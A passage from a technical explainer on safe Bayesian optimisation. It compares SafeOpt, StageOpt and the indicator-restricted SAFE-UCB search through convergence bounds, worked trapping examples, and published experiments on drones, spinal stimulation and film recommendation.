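The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that L really is a Lipschitz constant for f, that the seed is safe, that the noise is bounded, and that B limits the complexity of f, as measured by the kernel's norm. Let N be the number of inputs that the Lipschitz rule could reach from the seed if f were known exactly. Let t* be the smallest number of tests for which

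t* / (β²γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ)

Here λ is the noise variance, γ is the most information that t* tests could provide about f, and β takes its value at test t*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- Every test is safe, however long the search runs.
- From test t* onwards, the recommended input is at most ε worse than the best input reachable when f is known to within ε.

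The δ covers the whole run, so there is no need to divide it among the tests.

The number of tests in the bound grows at least in proportion to the size of the reachable set. Halving ε makes the number of tests roughly four times as large or more. A finer grid also increases it. Doubling the grid points along each of two parameters makes N about four times as large, even though the machine is the same.

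The bound is far too loose for planning experiments. With 100 reachable inputs, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the condition requires about 17,500β²γ tests. Even if β were only 2 and γ only 1, that would be 70,000 tests. The theorem uses the older formula described earlier, which can give a β above 300 in a run of 100 tests. The theorem is still useful because it shows that SafeOpt cannot stay stuck while there are more inputs it can reach.

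### Why a stage without expansion must end

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) write out the expansion part of the proof in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They divide the run into stages, and the safe set stays the same within each stage.

During a stage the intervals can only narrow. An input can therefore drop out of M or G, but none can join. SafeOpt keeps testing the widest interval on a list that only gets shorter, and the information available from the tests grows more slowly than their number. The widest interval therefore has to shrink. After n tests in the same stage, its width is at most

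√(Cβ²γ / n)

This eventually falls below ε. Suppose that at this point an input x′ outside the safe set is still reachable at accuracy ε. Some safe input x then satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Three things follow:

1. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander.
2. As an expander, x has an interval narrower than ε, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε.
3. That lower bound is high enough for the Lipschitz rule to certify x′, so the safe set grows and the stage ends.

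The only stage that can continue forever is one in which nothing more is reachable at accuracy ε.

This argument also explains why N appears in the bound. Each expansion adds at least one input to the safe set, which never includes anything outside the N reachable inputs. There can therefore be at most N expansions, followed by a final stage in which the set does not grow. The bound is N + 1 times the longest time a stage can take. It allows for the worst case, in which each expansion adds a single grid point, but one good result often certifies many.

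Once the confidence intervals of all potential maximisers are narrower than ε, the input with the highest lower bound is at most ε worse than the best input in the safe set.

The expansion argument does not carry over to an indicator-restricted search, because the search is not required to test expanders. In the table above, a UCB search may never test gain 3, so the interval there can stay wide and gain 4 can stay outside the safe set.

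### The value of β in practice

In practice, SafeOpt runs with a constant β such as 2 or 3, which removes the safety guarantee. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and co-authors measured the effect by running SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on one randomly generated function, each time from a random safe seed. In 2,862 runs, at least one test was unsafe. The Lipschitz constant did not cause these failures, because it was 10% above the function's steepest measured slope. A single function cannot show how common such failures are, but this one came from the class of functions that the theorem covers, and the model used the correct kernel.

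The theorem still holds with a newer formula for β, which often gives values not much larger than the usual heuristic values. However, this formula also needs the complexity limit B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this a severe limitation and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of a SafeOpt-type algorithm that depends on B.

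The proposed alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. The argument for it is that an engineer can more easily judge how fast a quantity may change than judge an abstract norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that a Lipschitz constant is similarly hard to estimate. It instead estimates B from the data and gives a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Both approaches keep the sets M and G, or close variants of them.

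### Several safety functions

SafeOpt treats an input as safe if it performs well enough. This failed when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a controller to move a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, one metre sideways. They measured performance by the average position error, and a limit on that error was the only safety condition. The search moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers, which followed the target closely but amplified measurement noise. The drone crashed, and they stopped the experiment. Performance drops abruptly at the point where the drone crashes, which a GP that assumes a smooth function does not predict.

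Their extension, SafeOpt-MC, has a separate model for performance f and for each safety function g₁ to g_q. An input enters the safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz rule for every safety function:

S = every x′ such that, for each i, some x in the previous S has lowᵢ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

The point x may differ between safety functions. For example, the result at one tested gain might show that a new gain keeps overshoot within its limit, while the result at another tested gain shows that the new gain keeps motor current within its limit.

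The potential maximisers depend only on the bounds for f. An input is an expander if, for at least one safety function, an optimistic result there would satisfy the Lipschitz rule at some input outside S. The next test is the input in M or G with the widest interval for any of the functions. When the functions have different units, a function with large values also has wide intervals and may determine most of the tests. To prevent this, Berkenkamp and co-workers suggest dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function.

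The theorem carries over with the same N and ε. The only important change is that γ counts q + 1 measurements per test, which makes the bound larger.

The quadrotor experiment added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed. The search then stopped widening the safe region before it reached the aggressive controllers. More damping allowed a slightly faster response within the limit.

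### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

Neither those experiments nor the first quadrotor study by Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Lipschitz constant L. The kernel already describes how smooth the function is. If L is too small, the search may test unsafe inputs, and if it is too large, the safe set hardly grows. In all of these studies, the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) alone determines whether an input is certified as safe, and the seed stays in the safe set.

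Expanders need a new definition because the old one uses L. For each safe input x, the algorithm adds an imaginary noiseless measurement at x, with value up(x), and recomputes the model. If any input outside S then has a lower bound of at least 0, x is an expander.

The single-gain example from the first section shows how optimistic this is. In that example, a test at gain 0 gave a result of 1, and with β = 2 the safe set ended at a gain of 0.47. The upper bound at this edge is 1.79, and an imaginary measurement of that value would extend the safe set to a gain of about 1.63, so the edge is an expander. If the real test gives only the predicted mean of 0.89, the set will extend to a gain of about 1.0.

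Recomputing the model for every safe input is slow and usually unnecessary. SafeOpt tests only the input with the widest interval, so an expander matters only if its interval is wider than that of every potential maximiser. The program can check the safe inputs with intervals that wide, starting from the widest, and stop at the first expander. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) defines an expander more simply, as the nearest safe input to some uncertified input.

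In the first study, the drone had two gains to tune, with 10,000 combinations on the grid, some of which would certainly have crashed it. The threshold had to be slightly below the initial controller's performance to leave a margin for certifying its neighbours. Over 30 flights, the search never tested an unsafe combination. It first tested a few combinations close to the initial gains, then spread out across the safe set, and finally concentrated near the best gains. Ordinary UCB would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable. This was one run on one drone, with cautious kernel settings.

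Without L, Berkenkamp and colleagues can still prove that every test is safe with probability 1 − δ if β has its theoretical value, but they do not prove that the search explores everything it could reach. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps the exploration guarantee by using the kernel's norm to limit how fast the function can change. But convergence in a finite number of tests still depends on β growing slowly enough, which the paper does not prove in general.

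Sui and colleagues suggested a compromise in 2015: an input enters the safe set if either the Lipschitz rule or the input's own lower confidence bound certifies it. They can prove a version of their theorem for this rule, but the total number of inputs replaces N + 1 in the theorem's bound. One reason is that the lower confidence bound may certify inputs that the Lipschitz rule could never reach.

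### StageOpt

StageOpt separates the two jobs that SafeOpt alternates between. In its first stage, it ignores performance and tests only expanders:

next input = the x in G with the widest interval for any safety function

This continues until all these intervals are narrower than ε or a fixed number of tests has passed. In the second stage, StageOpt runs UCB inside the safe set:

next input = the x in S with the highest μ_f(x) + βσ_f(x)

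This is SAFE-UCB, a form of the indicator-restricted rule. The safe set may still grow during the second stage, but only as a by-product.

Sui and colleagues prove a separate bound for each stage. The bound for the first is almost the same as SafeOpt's and also grows with N. The second stage finds an input within ζ of the best one in the expanded region, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most Y tests, where Y is the smallest number that satisfies

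(4√2 / √Y) · (B√γ + R√(2γ(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ

Here R is the noise limit from the previous section, and γ refers to Y tests. N does not appear in this condition. The indicator-restricted rule can therefore be relied on to find the best input in a region that is already wide enough, but the rule does nothing to widen the region.

Separating the stages also removes the need to compare interval widths for performance and safety. In medicine, it lets doctors ask a patient only about comfort at first and measure the treatment's benefit later. But the first stage may widen the safe region in directions where performance is poor. Later methods such as GoOSE try to avoid this.

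When there are several safety functions, an expander, as the paper defines it, must be able to certify a new input for all of them at once. This definition can miss an input that needs one neighbour to certify it for one function and a different neighbour for another. SafeOpt-MC's definition covers that case.

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to improve the grip of a patient with paralysed limbs by choosing stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The doctors were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the doctors' best choice. The study had only one patient and no control, and the method assumes that the patient's condition does not change, so some of the improvement could be recovery or practice. Widening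 the safe region can also be slow, since the algorithm took hundreds of trials to beat a choice that was available at the start.

### StageOpt, SafeOpt and constrained EI on synthetic functions

Sui and colleagues also compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions of two inputs, using a 25×25 grid. One setting had a single safety function, another had three with different lengthscales, and in a third the algorithms learned only which of two successive inputs performed better. Roughly the highest 31% of each safety function's values counted as safe. In each setting, the researchers drew 30 combinations of performance and safety functions and started each algorithm from 10 random safe seeds, with 100 tests per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the safe region had not grown for 10 tests, or after 80 tests at the latest.

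StageOpt expanded its safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best input sooner. The difference was small in the simplest setting, with one safety function and ordinary measurements. Replacing UCB with EI in the second stage made little difference. Sui and co-authors attribute this to StageOpt usually finding the whole reachable region quickly.

Two choices limit the conclusions about speed. The safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of the performance function. This probably favoured StageOpt, because SafeOpt compares the widths of all intervals, so its choices would depend mostly on the performance function unless the widths were rescaled. The detailed plots also leave out the first 40 tests, which matter most to someone who can run only 20 or 30. The two algorithms expanded the region in much the same way during those 40 tests.

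The third competitor was constrained EI, a method from Gelbart and colleagues that does not deliberately widen the safe region. It failed to find the optimum in the simplest setting, and Sui and co-authors left it out of the other comparisons. To match the whole-run guarantee of SafeOpt and StageOpt, they divided the permitted risk of δ = 0.1 among the T = 100 tests, giving constrained EI a limit of δ/T = 0.001 per test. They say it performed poorly because this strict limit made it explore much more cautiously.

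The result is therefore weak evidence against restricted search itself. The threshold corresponds to β = 3.09, but the paper illustrates SafeOpt and StageOpt with intervals of two standard deviations. If the comparison also used β = 2 for these two methods, they had a much larger safe set to choose from. They would also have lacked the whole-run guarantee that motivated the strict threshold, because that guarantee requires the theoretical β.

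Constrained EI was at a disadvantage both because its safe set was smaller and because its selection rule gives no reward for enlarging that set. The experiment does not show how much each contributed. Measuring the effect of the selection rule alone requires comparing methods that certify inputs as safe in the same way, as SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB did in the 2015 experiments.

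## Why can the restricted search get stuck at a local optimum?

The indicator-restricted rule gets stuck when the edge of the safe set looks worse than a peak inside it. The safe set usually grows only if the search tests inputs near its edge. A score based on performance alone does not favor testing an edge that performs poorly, even if much better settings lie beyond it. In 2015 experiments by Sui and colleagues, SAFE-UCB did worse on average than SafeOpt on random functions, but the two methods behaved similarly on film ratings and spinal stimulation data.

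The restricted search compares the scores of all inputs certified as safe, so it can jump from one peak to another within the safe set. It gets stuck at a local optimum only because the safe set doesn't reach the global one. Gradient ascent, by contrast, stops at the first peak it climbs. Berkenkamp and colleagues show an example in which a gradient method would never have left its starting point.

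### The condition for a trap

Let a be the local peak, the safe input that SAFE-UCB currently prefers. The search moves from a to an expander x only if x has the higher upper bound:

μ_f(x) + βσ_f(x) > μ_f(a) + βσ_f(a)

Each test of a reduces σ_f(a), so the right-hand side falls towards the true performance f(a). It never falls much further. With a constant β, the search is therefore stuck for good if every expander x satisfies

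μ_f(x) + βσ_f(x) < f(a)

In words, the model predicts that every expander is worse than the peak by more than β standard deviations. The condition assumes that testing the peak reveals nothing about the expanders, so the expanders' bounds do not change. It depends on the safety function g only through which inputs are expanders, and it does not depend on the performance of inputs outside the safe set. Bottero and colleagues describe a similar stall for a score based on information about the optimum.

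The condition is easy to meet when performance is also the safety measure. The safe region then ends where performance falls to the threshold, so inputs near that boundary perform poorly. To reach a second peak, the search may have to pass through safe inputs that perform poorly.

When the objective and safety functions are separate, the search can also favour the edge of the safe set over the rest of it. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, study problems in which high values are unsafe, such as finding the highest drug dose that patients tolerate. They point out that a search for the maximum then tends to move towards the safety threshold by itself.

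### An example with three inputs

Suppose a search has certified two inputs, A and B, as safe. A is a peak well inside the safe set, and B is at the edge. A third input, C, lies 0.5 beyond B and is not certified. Its true performance is 2.0, twice that of A, but this value is unknown during the search.

| Input | μ_f | σ_f | Upper bound on f, β = 2 | μ_g | σ_g | Lower bound on g, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
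| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.1 | clearly safe | 0.05 | clearly above 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The Lipschitz constant of g is 1, so the search can certify C once the lower bound on g at B reaches 0.5. B is an expander because its upper bound on g is 1.0, which is above 0.5.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a test of one input reveals nothing about the others and that every result equals the current mean. Only the standard deviations then change. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for performance and 0.1 for the safety margin. After n tests of an input, its variance is

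σₙ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n/λ)

where σ₀² is the variance before those tests and λ is the noise variance. Qin, Klabjan and Russo (2017), in *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*, use this update for independent options.

SAFE-UCB tests A because A's upper bound is 1.1 and B's is 0.8. The next test lowers A's upper bound to 1.07, and after 99 tests it is 1.01. It never falls below 1.0, while B's stays at 0.8, so SAFE-UCB tests A forever. Real results would vary around the mean, but A's predicted performance would have to drop by almost 0.2, about four of its initial standard deviations, before SAFE-UCB would switch to B.

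SafeOpt chooses between A and B by the width of their confidence intervals. A's intervals are 0.20 wide for both functions, and the wider of B's two intervals is initially 1.20 wide.

| Tests of B so far | σ_g at B | B's wider interval | Lower bound on g at B | That bound minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.20 | 0.200 | −0.300 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.36 | 0.421 | −0.079 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.27 | 0.467 | −0.033 |
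| 3 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 0.489 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.503 | 0.003 |

B's interval stays wider than A's until the fourth test, so SafeOpt tests B four times in a row. The lower bound on g at B is then 0.503. Since 0.503 − 0.5 is above 0, C enters the safe set.

From this point, SAFE-UCB would do just as well. If the model's prior for C's performance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, C's upper bound is 2.0, far above A's, so either method would test C next. SAFE-UCB misses C because it never tests B, and it would do the same if C's performance were 200.

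### One poor result at the edge can be enough

In a real GP, nearby inputs are correlated, and the search often tests the edge at first. The single-gain example from the first section shows how it can still get stuck. With β = 2 and performance as the safety measure, the safe set ended at a gain of 0.47 after the result of 1 at gain 0. If gains can't be negative, UCB within the set is highest at this edge, so SAFE-UCB tests there.

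Suppose the result is only 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.89. This is still well above the threshold of 0, and the safe set grows to a gain of about 0.71. But the model now predicts that performance falls as the gain rises. The upper bound at the new edge is 0.45, and no certified gain has a higher upper bound than gain 0, where performance is known to be 1. SAFE-UCB therefore returns to gain 0 and stays there, since repeating a noiseless measurement provides no new information.

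Any result below about 0.59 at the edge has the same effect. Under the model, such a result has a probability of about 25%, so it would not be unusual for the search to get stuck after two tests. The version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant would continue from the new edge, which is still an expander.

### Temporary and permanent traps

In the three-input example, the search stays stuck permanently with a constant β but only temporarily with EI. EI at A shrinks towards zero as the estimate of A's performance becomes more precise, so any other input with a positive score must eventually score higher than A.

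The version of EI that Qin and colleagues use measures improvement over the highest predicted mean, which is 1.0. At A, EI is 0.05 × 0.399, or about 0.020. At B it is

−0.8 × 0.00383 + 0.3 × 0.0114 ≈ 0.00035

A's EI is therefore about 56 times B's. After n further tests of A, its EI has fallen by a factor of √(n + 1), so the search tests A about 3,200 times before it tries B.

Even then, it tests B only once. That test reduces σ_f at B from 0.3 to 0.049, which puts B's predicted performance 16 standard deviations below A's. EI at B drops to about 10⁻⁶¹, and the search would need some 10¹¹⁹ more tests of A before it tested B again. Certifying C takes four tests of B, so the trap is permanent in practice, although mathematically it is temporary.

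The long wait is typical of EI. Qin and colleagues cite a result by Ryzhov for noisy, independent options: out of n tests, EI uses a number proportional to only log n on inferior options. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, discusses the same result and shows that testing inferior options so rarely slows the identification of the best one, even without safety constraints. As tests accumulate, the probability that some other option is the best falls only polynomially under EI, but exponentially under better rules. Neglecting inferior inputs can do much more harm in a safe search, because testing one may be the only way to reach a better input.

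Qin and colleagues propose a simple change, top-two EI. With probability one half, it tests the input with the highest EI, and otherwise it tests the strongest rival. In the example, B is the only rival, so it would get about every second test, and C would be certified after about eight tests. But the method favors strong rivals, and an input at the edge of the safe set may be a weak one. If the safe set also contained an input with a performance of 0.9, B would get only about one test in 250, according to their formula for the long-run shares.

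### Raising β

A larger β makes uncertain inputs more attractive. B's upper bound is 0.2 + 0.3β, which exceeds 1.0 when β is above 2.67. With β = 2.8, SAFE-UCB tests A 12 times and then B.

If the safety condition uses the same β, only values between 2.67 and 3 lead the search to B. When β is above 3, the lower bound on g at B, 0.6 − 0.2β, is negative, so B drops out of the safe set and the search can't test it.

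With β = 2.8, one test of B is again too few to reach C. The test lowers the upper bound on f at B from 1.04 to 0.34, so SAFE-UCB returns to A and never tests B again. The lower bound on g at B is then 0.35, below the 0.5 that C requires.

Letting β grow, as the theoretical formulas do, doesn't help in this example if the same β is used both to choose tests and to judge safety. SAFE-UCB tests B only while βσ_f(B) is at least 0.8, but C enters the safe set only when βσ_g(B) is at most 0.1. Each test of B measures both functions, and after the first test σ_g is always at least nearly twice σ_f. The search therefore stops testing B long before the estimate of B's safety margin is precise enough to add C to the safe set.

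Using two different values of β removes this conflict. Suppose β stays at 2 in the safety condition and is 40 in the score. SAFE-UCB then makes its fourth test of B after 32 tests of A, so it certifies C after 36 tests in total. SAFE-UCB never makes a fourth test of B unless the β in the score is above about 28. With a value this large, predicted performance has little effect on which input the search tests next until it has tested every certified input many times.

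### Why a pure variance score does not stall

Safe active learning leaves predicted performance out of the score and tests the safe input with the largest σ_f. An input's score then falls towards zero as the search tests it, whether the results are good or bad. A rarely tested edge of the safe region keeps its high score until the search tests inputs there.

In the three-input example, this rule starts with B because 0.3 is larger than 0.05. It then alternates between A and B, testing B for the fourth time on test 7. If the score is σ_g instead, the rule chooses B for its first four tests, as SafeOpt does.

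The general argument extends the previous section's argument for SafeOpt to the whole safe set. It applies most directly when the score includes the uncertainty about safety, because if f is much smoother than g, σ_f at the edge can become small while σ_g there is still large. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) bounds how quickly the predictive variances fall for a related rule, which plans whole trajectories of inputs and maximises the determinant of their predicted covariance.

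Losalka and Scarlett compared the variance rule with SafeOpt and their own method, M-SafeUCB, running each method five times on each of five simulated problems. These included a clinical trial in which toxicity rose with dose and the patient's age, and a pendulum that had to swing upright without going past the top. The variance rule found the safe region about as well as the other two methods, and all three stayed within the safety limit. But its regret was generally higher, because many of its tests were far from the best permitted value.

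This comparison is an easy test of whether the variance rule stalls. In each problem, one variable controlled the level of caution, and its lowest setting was known to be safe with every value of the other variables. The search therefore never had to cross a poor region to reach a new part of the input space.

SAFE-UCB could still stall in such a problem. In the clinical trial, a dose counts as safe if the upper bound on its toxicity is at most the threshold, and the aim is to get as close to the threshold as possible. At almost any age, some dose has an upper bound equal to the threshold, so SAFE-UCB can keep returning to the same age without finding a higher score elsewhere. Losalka and Scarlett warn that SAFE-UCB would concentrate on a small region and ignore the rest. The stall would not keep the search from an optimum here, because a dose at the threshold is equally good at any age,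 but it would leave the doctors without a safe dose for most patients. M-SafeUCB instead takes the highest dose that counts as safe at each age and then chooses the age where the model is most uncertain.

### When tests inside the safe set also reveal the edge

The search can get stuck this way only if tests are informative mainly about nearby inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel, tests at a peak reveal little about the edge of the safe set if it is several lengthscales away. With a linear kernel, the whole function depends on a limited number of coefficients, and tests in one region can determine all of them. The confidence intervals at the edge then narrow even if the search never tests there, so the safe set can grow while the search tests only good inputs.

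*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses this effect in an algorithm called SGP-UCB. The algorithm first tests random inputs from the safe seed until the safe set has grown enough. It then runs UCB within the safe set, which is again SAFE-UCB. As in StageOpt, the restricted search is therefore used only in the second phase, although the first phase of SGP-UCB never tests inputs outside the seed.

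Losalka and Scarlett explain why such a first phase fails with some kernels. The Matérn kernel, a common choice for less smooth functions, allows bumps that are exactly zero outside a small region. Suppose the function is zero throughout the seed and has several such bumps outside it, some safe and some not. Every test in the seed then returns zero plus noise, whichever bumps are safe, so no number of these tests is enough to determine where the search may go next.

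### SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt on random functions

The most direct evidence of trapping comes from the 2015 experiments, in which Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB, which used the same certification rule, and with ordinary UCB, which had no safety constraints. All the experiments used the same measure for performance and safety.

For the first experiment, they drew 100 random functions of two inputs from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, on a 50×50 grid. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from the slopes of several such functions. For each function, they picked 100 random inputs where its value was above the safety threshold and started a separate run from each. Each method thus had 10,000 runs of 100 tests each.

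Simple regret was measured against the best input reachable from the seed if there were no noise. On average, SafeOpt had lower regret than SAFE-UCB. Ordinary UCB had negative regret because it could test unsafe inputs and find values above the reachable optimum. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely tested an input whose value was below the threshold.

Sui and colleagues attribute the difference to SAFE-UCB getting stuck at a local optimum in some runs. In those runs, it failed to expand the safe set from boundary points that, like input B in the example, performed poorly and lay only slightly above the threshold.

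The 2015 paper doesn't report how many runs got stuck. An average regret of 0.1 could mean that one run in ten ended 1.0 below the optimum or that every run ended 0.1 below it, which are very different risks for an engineer with a single machine. It is also impossible to tell from a run of 100 tests whether the search is stuck for good or just slow. Knowing the value of β would help, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that the 2015 paper doesn't give its precise settings and infers that it used a heuristic value.

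The experiment also suits SafeOpt in two ways. The functions matched the model's assumptions exactly, because Sui and colleagues wanted to check their theory. A single function also measured both performance and safety, so points at the safety threshold always performed poorly. The result shows that trapping is common or severe enough to affect the average, but not how often it would happen on a machine where performance and safety are separate.

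### Film ratings and spinal stimulation

The task in the second experiment was to recommend films to users without suggesting any they would dislike. The data were ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues used part of the data to describe each film by 20 numbers, and modelled a new user's ratings as a GP with a linear kernel over those numbers. A film was safe if the user's rating was at least the mean of all ratings. The methods could recommend only films the user had rated, and each run had 300 tests.

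All methods reached zero regret quickly. SafeOpt explored a slightly larger share of the reachable films than SAFE-UCB, and both very rarely recommended an unsafe one. Ordinary UCB broke the safety rule much sooner. When allowed to continue after a violation, it tested nearly all the reachable films, but its recommendations had a lower mean rating.

For one user, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. The first four recommendations were:

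| Method | First four films |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars*, *Heavy Metal* |
| SAFE-UCB | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek*, *Raiders of the Lost Ark* |
| Ordinary UCB | *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave*, *So I Married an Axe Murderer* |

Only the last film in the table was below the threshold.

These data were very unlikely to show the search getting stuck at a local optimum. Ratings have only five values, so many films may tie for the best, and the run in the table started from a film that already had the highest possible rating. With the linear kernel, a user's rating of one film also changes the predictions for all the others, so SAFE-UCB could learn about films at the edge of the safe set without recommending them.

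The third experiment used measurements from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each setting consisted of four numbers that gave the positions of the two poles of an electrode array, and the aim was to maximize activity in the leg muscles. Settings that produced too weak a response counted as unsafe, because bad settings hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. Sui and colleagues fitted a squared-exponential kernel to 351 stimulations at 126 different settings, and again ran each method for up to 300 tests.

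SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB both safely explored a large part of the reachable set, and the mean responses to the settings they tested were very close. Ordinary UCB soon broke the safety rule and had a clearly lower mean response. Unlike the film model, this model used a local kernel, so trapping was possible. But the paper does not report regret for this experiment. Two searches can have the same mean response even if only one finds the best setting, so the similar means don't rule out trapping in individual runs.

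Engineers can repeat the comparison on their own problems because the published SafeOpt software includes an option to use SAFE-UCB instead of SafeOpt's usual rule for choosing the next test.

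## When does the restricted search converge faster?

The indicator-restricted search avoids the tests that SafeOpt runs on poor settings at the edge of the safe set, and it doesn't have to identify which inputs are expanders. It can converge sooner when the best setting is already in the safe set, or when performance improves towards the edge, so that searching for better performance also widens the set. Experiments support the saving in computing time but give little evidence that the restricted search needs fewer tests. In the closest comparison with an expander method, it did slightly worse.

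### Tests, computing time and cumulative regret

"Faster" can refer to the number of tests, the computing time or the cumulative regret. The number of tests matters most when each test is slow, as in the spinal stimulation study, where 564 trials took ten weeks. Computing time hardly matters there, but it does when tests are quick. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes tuning the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that produces X-ray pulses and gives a measurement in less than a second. If the program took a minute to choose each test, the laser would be idle almost all the time.

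Cumulative regret matters when every poor test causes some loss. Fast convergence by any of these measures is useful only if the search ends at the right point. For example, a search that tests the same mediocre gain every time has converged immediately. Regret measured against the reachable or global optimum reveals this problem, whereas a plot of the chosen settings shows only that they have stopped changing.

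### When widening pays for itself

Suppose widening the safe set takes n tests, each of which performs worse by c than the best setting known so far. With probability p, it leads to a setting that is better by G. Over a run of T tests, widening lowers the expected cumulative regret if

p · G · (T − n) > n · c

In the first section's example of two searches, where n was 10, c was 0.3 and G was 0.2, widening was certain to succeed and broke even at test 25. If the engineer gives widening an even chance of success, the break-even point moves to test 40, and with a one in ten chance it moves to test 160. With a budget of 20 tests, the restricted search has lower cumulative regret even if a better setting certainly exists.

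If only the final setting counts, the poor performance during widening doesn't matter, and the widening search is ahead from its eleventh test. A small number of tests therefore favours the restricted search mainly when every test has to perform well, or when there are too few tests to complete the widening.

### The cost of computing expanders

SafeOpt finds expanders with the Lipschitz rule by comparing safe inputs with uncertified ones. The table shows the number of these pairs if each parameter has 100 possible values and half of the grid is safe.

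| Parameters | Grid points | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 250 billion |

A program can skip many of the pairs, but it still needs the grid. Kirschner and colleagues consider SafeOpt difficult to apply with more than three parameters. This limit still affects experiments. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) compares its method with the original SafeOpt on low-dimensional problems and with a different version above three dimensions.

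A coarser grid saves computing time but can stop the search. Even five values for each of ten parameters make 9.8 million points, and neighbouring values are a quarter of the range apart. If a good result shows only that settings within a fifth of the range are safe, no neighbour enters the safe set. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) warns of this problem for more than ten parameters.

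The restricted search doesn't need a grid because it only has to maximise a score, which an optimiser can do by gradient ascent within the safe set. But other methods keep the expanders and still avoid the full grid. Kirschner and co-workers draw a line through the best point so far, run SafeOpt on that line alone, and then repeat with another line. They used this method to tune up to 40 parameters of the laser while keeping electron losses within a limit.

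Using less computation does not reduce the number of tests a large space requires. Kirschner and co-workers prove that, for a search along random lines without safety constraints, the remaining error shrinks as (1/K)^(2/(d−1)), where K is the number of lines and d is the number of independent directions that affect the result. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10 lines when d is 3 and 100,000 when d is 11.

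### When better performance lies towards the edge

If the optimum is already in the safe set, tests made only to widen the set are wasted. The restricted search then works like ordinary UCB or EI on a smaller region, as in StageOpt's second stage. The engineer rarely knows that the optimum is in the set, though a long history of running the machine may suggest it.

The restricted search can also do well from a small safe set if performance rises towards the set's edge. Suppose the safety margin is g(x) = 5 − x, performance increases with the gain x, and measurements have no noise. The engineer starts at a gain of 1 and uses a Lipschitz constant of 2, twice the true slope. The margin there is 4, which certifies gains up to 3. Performance is highest at that edge, so the search tests 3, finds a margin of 2 and certifies gains up to 4. The next tests are at 4, 4.5 and 4.75. Each test halves the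 distance to the true limit of 5, and the sixth test after the start is within 0.1 of it. A method designed to widen the safe set would have chosen the same gains.

Speed in this example also depends heavily on the certificate. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, each test would cover only a tenth of the remaining distance, and either method would need about 35 tests to get just as close.

The conditions are worse when performance is also the safety measure and has to stay above a threshold, because settings near the true limit then perform poorly. Early in the search, the edge of the certified set may still perform well, because certification usually stops far short of the true limit. Better results also certify larger regions. With a threshold of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a noiseless result of 0.2 certifies everything within a distance of 0.2, and a result of 1.0 certifies everything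 within 1.0. Climbing the nearest peak therefore widens the certified set, and the difficulty begins only past the peak, where performance falls.

This drawback disappears in the dose-finding problems of Losalka and Scarlett, where high values are the dangerous ones.

### How the certificate affects speed

Two methods can differ in speed because one uses a less strict test to certify inputs as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Fiedler and co-authors, measures this effect. The authors first checked how often the confidence bounds fail with the common heuristic β = 2, which carries no guarantee. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set. On average, the function left the confidence band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, though this rate varied widely between functions.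 The check covered a range four times as wide as the range the measurements came from, so many of these failures may have been far from any data.

They then ran several versions of SafeOpt on 100 random functions of one input, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 tests per run. The same function determined both performance and safety. Some versions used the newer formula for β, which needs the complexity limit B. The true value of B was 10. In the table, final performance is how far the setting with the best predicted performance is above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible height above it.

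| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
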